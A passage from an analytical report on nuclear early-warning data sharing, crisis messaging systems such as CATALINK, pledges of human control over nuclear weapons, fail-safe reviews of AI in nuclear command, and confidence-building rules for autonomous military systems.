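Even a half-trusted feed nearly halves the estimate. But trust is likely to be lowest in a crisis, when a false alarm is most dangerous. Forden argued in 2001 that Moscow would not rely on American information at such a time, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own system instead. Repairing it would have given Russian commanders data they did not have to take on trust, but it would have cost more. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a filtered American feed would cost about $5 million over five years, while launching seven warning satellites that Russia had built but left on the ground would cost about $200 million.

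A warning feed is easier to believe when the sender has no reason to lie, as when a third country launches the missile. Bruce Blair, an early supporter of the joint centre, told The Christian Science Monitor that the American and Russian systems together would detect launches 20 to 70 per cent better than either alone. For example, Russia's radars could detect launches in the Middle East, and American satellites could add to the radar data.

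### Errors, blind spots and deception

A feed can also carry one side's mistake to the other. Suppose Soviet officers had been watching NORAD's data during the false alarm of November 1979. They would have known that American screens were showing a massive Soviet attack and that the Soviet Union had fired nothing. They could have told the Americans beside them that the data were wrong, but they would have said the same during a real attack. Moscow might meanwhile have put its forces on alert in case the Americans retaliated, and American sensors could have detected that alert.

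Having officers check data before sharing them would prevent many such errors, but launch data lose most of their value within about half an hour.

Sharing data also reveals gaps in a system's coverage, because both sides can see when a launch appears on one display but not on the one beside it. Forden and colleagues reported in 2000 that Russia's satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. If American launches in the area they covered came at random times, each would have a 29 per cent chance of falling in a gap, and after ten launches there would be a 97 per cent chance that the Russian display had missed at least one (1 − (17/24)¹⁰). Each side could limit this exposure by filtering its data more heavily, but that would make the feed less useful.

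An attacker could hide its own launch, invent a launch by a third country as a distraction, or share accurate data for years so that the other side would believe a false report at a critical moment. JDEC's designers reduced this danger by keeping each side's own sensors and displays separate. Russian officers would have treated the American data as a supplement to their own, and could have ignored it.

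### Three ways to connect

The danger a link adds depends on where its information enters the other command. A telephone or text line delivers it to a person. A JDEC-style display shows it to officers, who decide whether to pass it on. A direct feed would put it into the other side's warning software.

| Safeguard | Voice or text line | Display watched by officers | Feed into software |
|---|---|---|---|
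| Someone can stop an error before it spreads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each side's own sensor data stay separate | Yes | Yes | Only if the software keeps them apart |
| Officers can ask the other side about a report | Yes | Yes, in person | Only through another channel |
| Sender can hide gaps in its coverage | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Time before the other command can react | Minutes or longer | A minute or two | Seconds |

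The voice or text line keeps the most safeguards but carries the least information, and it is useless if nobody with authority answers. The display comes closer to an independent check, and officers on both sides can still notice when a report makes no sense.

No rivals are known to have built a direct feed, and its speed would be a poor reason to build one. Software that combined the rival's data with a country's own sensor readings could hide a disagreement between them, the same problem Richter and Tom raised about sensor fusion in China. If the rival's data could cancel an alarm, a country planning an attack could silence its victim's warning system. A hacker or a faulty computer on one side could also put the other side's forces on alert if the data could raise an alarm. Such a feed would complete the loop Raushenbakh described, with no officer in between, if it were connected to automated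 response rules on both sides.

Programmers could avoid most of these risks by labelling the rival's data, storing them separately and preventing them from triggering or cancelling anything. The feed would then go back to being a display, useful only to someone looking at it.

### Current proposals

Recent proposals concentrate on notices and messages. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the Pacific. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that China had told them beforehand, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only hours ahead and gave too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. In August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches, according to Jiji Press's *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice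 of Missile Launches*. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs (2026), points to the 145-member Hague Code of Conduct as one way to give such notice.

Advance notice of launches would be a modest, inexpensive improvement. It lets officers match a launch they detect with one they were expecting, and it requires no access to anyone's sensors. It cannot identify a false alarm caused by sunlight or a faulty chip, because there is no launch to announce.

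In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The most developed technical proposal is CATALINK, a crisis messaging system for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is developing the system, says that some pairs of these states have no direct line and that no hotline connects more than two of them. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines. An early study published by the Nautilus Institute (2020) called for "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible.

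With CATALINK, a leader would type a text message on a small device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route for it through an always-on radio network designed to keep working when cables and satellites fail. The designs are open source, so each government could inspect them without trusting the others. Switzerland and Germany are funding the work through 2027, but CATALINK is still only a design.

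In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology ran an exercise in Geneva on the problem CATALINK is meant to solve, using four fictional nuclear-armed countries. The institute's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) reports that, in the scenario, damage to undersea cables first cut internet and military communications, and other failures followed. The players were increasingly unable to tell deliberate deception from broken equipment. Some tried to communicate through social media and public speeches, but the other countries had little reason to believe them.

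Participants also worried about AI-generated voices and video, which make an ordinary telephone call easier to fake. They recommended cryptographic checks on every message. These checks can show that a message came from the president's device and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the president is telling the truth.

David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the workshop that even a robust line fails if the other side hesitates to answer. The Puck is designed to deliver messages within minutes, which may be fast enough to explain a collision at sea or an unexpected alert. But a missile fired from a submarine near the coast could land in about ten minutes, leaving the two leaders time for no more than a message or two.

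## Rules and agreements that could limit the danger

A message to the other side's leader helps only after something has gone wrong. Governments could also act earlier by weakening the links through which an error could spread from one command to the other. Some of these measures are promises to a rival, and others are changes a country could make alone.

| Measure | Link it would mainly weaken | Could a rival check it? |
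|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Automated responses | No |
| Fail-safe reviews | Any link that starts with an error inside one command | Only that a review took place |
| Labels on AI-made intelligence | AI-made assessments | No |
| Independent sensors and AI models | Common inputs | Sensors partly, models no |
| Giving up launch on warning | All of them, by adding time | Stored warheads yes, changed war plans no |
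| Halts on automated operations | Automated responses | Only partly |
| Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft | Mutual observation | Mostly, because their behaviour is visible |

### Who has promised human control

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had until then resisted such a declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. As Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, the United States, the United Kingdom and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, in a joint document for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

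On 1 December 2025, a year after the US-Chinese statement, the UN General Assembly adopted Mexico's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including any that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not by themselves initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. It is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the reasons that some of these states offered.

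| Country | Does the resolution mention a pledge by it? | Vote | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Yes | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| Russia | No | Against | The nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first |
| China | Yes | Abstained | Similar to those of the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | No | Abstained | The text missed risks outside NC3 and differences between countries' practices |
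| India | No | Abstained | – |
| Israel, North Korea | No | Against | – |

The Western objection is partly right. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament and does not consider that AI might catch a false alarm. The resolution's scope may have mattered more. The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system, so a government could support the statement but not the resolution. The United States had also become more hostile to international rules on AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in the same session it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, because it feared a "global governance regime".

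The NPT's members discussed human control over nuclear weapons at their review conference in April and May 2026. The first draft of the final document referred to it and to the risks of entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces (South Asia Monitor, *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe*). *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, among the supporters of some version of the human-control language. Russia called the language unnecessary, and the negotiators dropped it. It would not have taken effect even if they had kept it, because the conference ended without an agreed document, largely due to a dispute between the United States and Iran (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

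Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states intend to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That fits Russia better than the others. According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts. Four of the other nuclear-armed states had already made the promise, although none of them had voted for the UN resolution.

President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The agreement covers conventional weapons, which the 2024 statement did not, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Taken literally, the agreement would rule out the automatic modes that warships already use against incoming missiles,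 so the leaders presumably meant something narrower. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In the latest appeal, made at a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

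Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify promises to keep humans in control. Inspectors can count missiles, but launch software looks the same from outside whether or not it waits for a person, and engineers could change it after an inspection. Four decades after Russia's Perimeter system entered service, outsiders still disagree about whether a person makes the final decision.

### What the pledges leave out

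People controlled the decision to launch in all four of the best-known false alarms, in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, so a promise of human control would not have changed them. The 2024 statement by the United States and China also doesn't cover raising an alert or dispersing missiles, the steps most likely to set off a rival's reaction. Both countries could keep their promise and still lead each other to raise alert levels.

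The larger gap is in warning and intelligence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they need AI to keep up. Such reliance may already have begun at US Strategic Command. Its commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The remark does not show whether those streams include missile warnings. The command also analyses many other kinds of data, so Scharre and Depp could also be right that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon.

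Some pledges cover more than the launch decision. The 2022 American nuclear policy review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions, and the British and French wording is similar. Informing a decision presumably includes warning of an attack. But the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 would have met this requirement, because an analyst questioned the chatbot and circulated its answer. A useful rule would also have to cover what the person sees and checks.

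Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they build on the 2024 statement by creating an AI hotline and discussing how to handle AI errors. Each government could, for example, agree to tell the other at once if it finds that an AI error caused one of its military moves. If American forces had boarded the ship, such a message would have given Chinese officers an explanation other than deliberate aggression, but it would also have required Washington to admit an embarrassing mistake within hours. After the summit, China announced a dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

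### Fail-safe reviews and a limit on accidents

A country can look for dangerous errors in its own command without waiting for its rival. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews. In these reviews, independent experts periodically examine nuclear weapons and related systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority.

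Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test new technology adequately. The organisation thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. Reviewers would therefore first have to find out where AI is in use, including in intelligence work that doesn't directly involve missiles. Few people are qualified to do this, because those who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

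Secrecy limits what a rival could learn from a review, but this matters less than it does for a treaty, because a country that finds a fault in its own warning system becomes safer whatever its rival does. Acting on the findings is a harder problem than secrecy. In 1979, for example, the US Air Force accepted NORAD's computers despite its auditors' warnings.

Saltini and Pan would go further and set a numerical limit on the chance of an accidental launch, for example 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from nuclear power regulation, where in 1986 American regulators set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. This kind of rule specifies the result and lets engineers choose how to achieve it. The regulators illustrate this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever mechanism. Saltini and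 Pan think this approach suits AI because countries will use AI in different ways, and a list of required safeguards would soon be out of date.

Engineers would estimate the risk by following an error through each safeguard. For example, suppose an AI system reports a nonexistent missile attack once a year. Other software fails to correct the report 1 time in 100, officers who check the original sensor data miss the error 1 time in 100, and leaders who receive the report order a launch 1 time in 1,000. The risk is then 1 in 10 million a year, which is the proposed limit. If the officers instead check the report with the same AI model and miss half of the errors, the risk is 50 times the limit, even though the same number of people are involved.

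Governments could use the calculation to compare two designs, but not to show that they had met the limit. A country would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that its annual risk was below 1 in 10 million. Estimates built up from separate safeguards depend on guesses about how leaders would behave. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times the proposed limit. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk confidently, but say that even this would be worth knowing, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

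### Labels and independent sources

Labels are the most direct answer to the false report about the Chinese ship. Shanahan's disclosure proposal would apply the idea at the highest level. For ordinary intelligence reports, a label would need to show which steps a model carried out, what original evidence it used and whether a person had checked that evidence. A label reading only "Produced with AI" would soon mean little, because almost every report might carry it.

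A label could also make officers too sceptical. In Wehsener and colleagues' tabletop exercise, players trusted human advisers more than machines and discounted the output of AI tools. The West Point cadets also erred more often by rejecting AI advice than by following it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little, after it has improved. A label that leads to the original evidence helps in either case, because the officer can check the claim instead of guessing how far to trust the machine.

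Labels show where a report came from, but two reports are independent only if the sensors and models behind them fail in different ways. Kim and colleagues' comparison of language models showed that buying from two companies is not enough to ensure this. A better test is to check, when one system gives a false alarm, whether the other does too.

This test can take a long time. In the earlier worked example, a satellite system gave about nine false alarms a year. If a second system repeated one in five of them, the command would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a repeat within 14 false alarms, or about a year and a half. If the second system repeated only one in 100, reaching the same chance would take 299 false alarms, or more than 30 years. If AI removed nine out of ten false alarms, that wait would exceed 300 years. Even a link this weak can badly mislead an operator who sees two alarms.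 Testing with simulated alarms would be faster, but would cover only the faults that the designers think of, and RSIS notes that there is little data from which to judge AI in nuclear command.

The safest backup for an AI warning system may be a simple one, such as a display of satellite and radar readings that no AI model has processed. It would add some cost and work, but comparing computer warnings with raw sensor readings exposed NORAD's computer errors.

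Rivals would find it harder to make sure that their commands don't use the same model, because each would have to reveal which models it uses. That would show the other side which weaknesses to attack.

### More time to decide

Checking original evidence takes time that a president may not have. The simplest way to gain time is to take launch on warning out of war plans without changing the missiles themselves. A president could then wait for a second sensor, a reply from the other leader or the predicted time of impact. The Obama administration took a small step in this direction in 2013, when it told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans but keep the ability to do it.

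Even a short delay could help a great deal. In Barrett and colleagues' model of a crisis, giving American leaders ten more minutes to decide about a submarine attack would cut the share of alarms still unresolved at the time of decision from about 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. The real benefit might be smaller, because serious alarms can take much longer to resolve than the model's average, as the alarm on 3 June 1980 did.

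A government could also make its missiles physically slower to fire, for example by storing the warheads separately, as China is thought to do with most of its own. Inspectors could check that warheads were in storage, but not whether a president had given up the option of launching on warning, because a change of plan would not visibly change the missiles.

The main objection to making missiles slower to launch is that it could weaken deterrence. If an enemy knows that silo missiles will not launch before its own warheads land, it may hope to destroy them all in a first strike. Missiles that take longer to prepare also add a danger in a crisis, because each side may rush to ready its weapons before the other does. Satellites would probably detect these preparations, which in the earlier formula for alerts would strengthen each side's reaction to the other during the crisis.

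This objection is strong for a country that keeps most of its weapons in silos but much weaker for one with submarines hidden at sea. It also applies more to storing warheads than to changing plans. An attacker could never be sure that a president with ready missiles would wait, so changing plans would keep much of the deterrent effect. For the same reason, it would do little to reassure a rival. Changing plans still looks like the better first step for the United States because it gives the president more time and does not start a race to rearm.

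*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a country's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack also affects how it uses AI. Horowitz argues that the surer a country is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. If faster conventional war makes leaders fear losing their weapons or their ability to command them, they may adopt launch on warning or give junior commanders authority to fire. AI could add to that fear by helping drones follow mobile missiles or helping sensors in narrow seas detect submarines.

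A promise to keep submarines far from the other country's coasts would also be hard to verify. Each navy would have to track the other's submarines, and a country whose submarines are easy to track loses the force that lets it wait before responding to an apparent attack.

### Why a halt needs trust

Giving a president more minutes to decide would not slow down machines that are already reacting to each other. No institution can halt two rival militaries at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading, so a military circuit breaker would have to be a rule that each side applied to itself. For example, both might agree to stop all automated operations for ten minutes if their ships or aircraft exchanged more than a certain number of shots.

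A commander who stops while the rival continues may lose ships that could have defended themselves. The following losses are invented, and a higher number is worse:

| Loss to this side | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This side stops | 0 | 30 |
| This side continues | 5 | 20 |

Both sides do best if both stop, since even a side that fires on a rival that has stopped loses something as the conflict grows. But stopping is the better choice for a commander only if the chance that the rival will also stop, *q*, is high enough:

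30 × (1 − *q*) < 5 × *q* + 20 × (1 − *q*)

This gives a *q* of more than two-thirds. The rival faces the same choice, so each side must also believe that the other trusts it to stop. The result depends heavily on how much a side loses if it stops alone.

| Loss from stopping alone | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 21 | 17% |
| 30 | 67% |
| 60 | 89% |

The faster the weapons, the more a side loses by halting its automated systems, so a halt is hardest to agree on in the battles where people can't keep up. Agreeing to pause only automatic alerts and movements of forces should be easier, because a side usually loses little by pausing these for ten minutes.

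Each side would also have to see that the other had stopped, which is difficult because paused software looks much like software waiting to fire. A missile fired just before the halt could still hit a ship during it, since an anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to travel 100 kilometres. The crew might then think that the enemy had broken the agreement. An enemy could also trigger the halt with false signals or a few cheap drones, to stop the other side's defences before a real attack.

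A state can adopt some limits without its rival's consent. For example, a navy could allow its software a fixed number of automatic movements an hour and then require an officer to restart it, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles. This would limit the navy's own reactions whatever the other side did, which can be enough to stop a spiral of alerts. An enemy that discovered the limit could try to exploit it, but would gain less because the software could still defend against missiles.

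### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Governments have made slow progress on treaties about the weapons themselves. Wehsener and colleagues see considerable obstacles to formal arms control for AI, partly because it is unclear whether to limit the technology or certain uses of it. Nations at UN talks on autonomous weapons committed in November 2026 to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and others weakened the text, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

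Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a more modest agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and some ships had collided. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review incidents.

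In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes a new version of the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China on the same subject. If it also copied the 1972 rules of conduct, it might require uncrewed ships to keep a minimum distance from crewed ones, show that they are uncrewed, and have an operator whom a nearby captain could reach by radio.

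Rules of conduct avoid most of the verification problem. Neither navy needs to read the other's software, because both can see whether a vessel kept its distance or pointed a weapon. If one side breaks the rules, the other can complain at the next meeting or stop following them too. The information-sharing part is harder to check and riskier to offer, since an enemy could use a full account of how a system reacts to trick it.

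The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement relied on captains who could understand its rules and be held responsible for breaking them. A machine-learning system may follow a rule in every test and then break it in a situation its designers did not anticipate. Rules also would not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea while the agreement was in force.

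Uncrewed vessels would make it harder to judge whether an incident at sea was deliberate, because a government could order a provocation and then blame the software. Regular meetings between the two navies offer some protection, since a navy that repeatedly reports the same malfunction will find it harder to persuade the other that the next incident is an accident.
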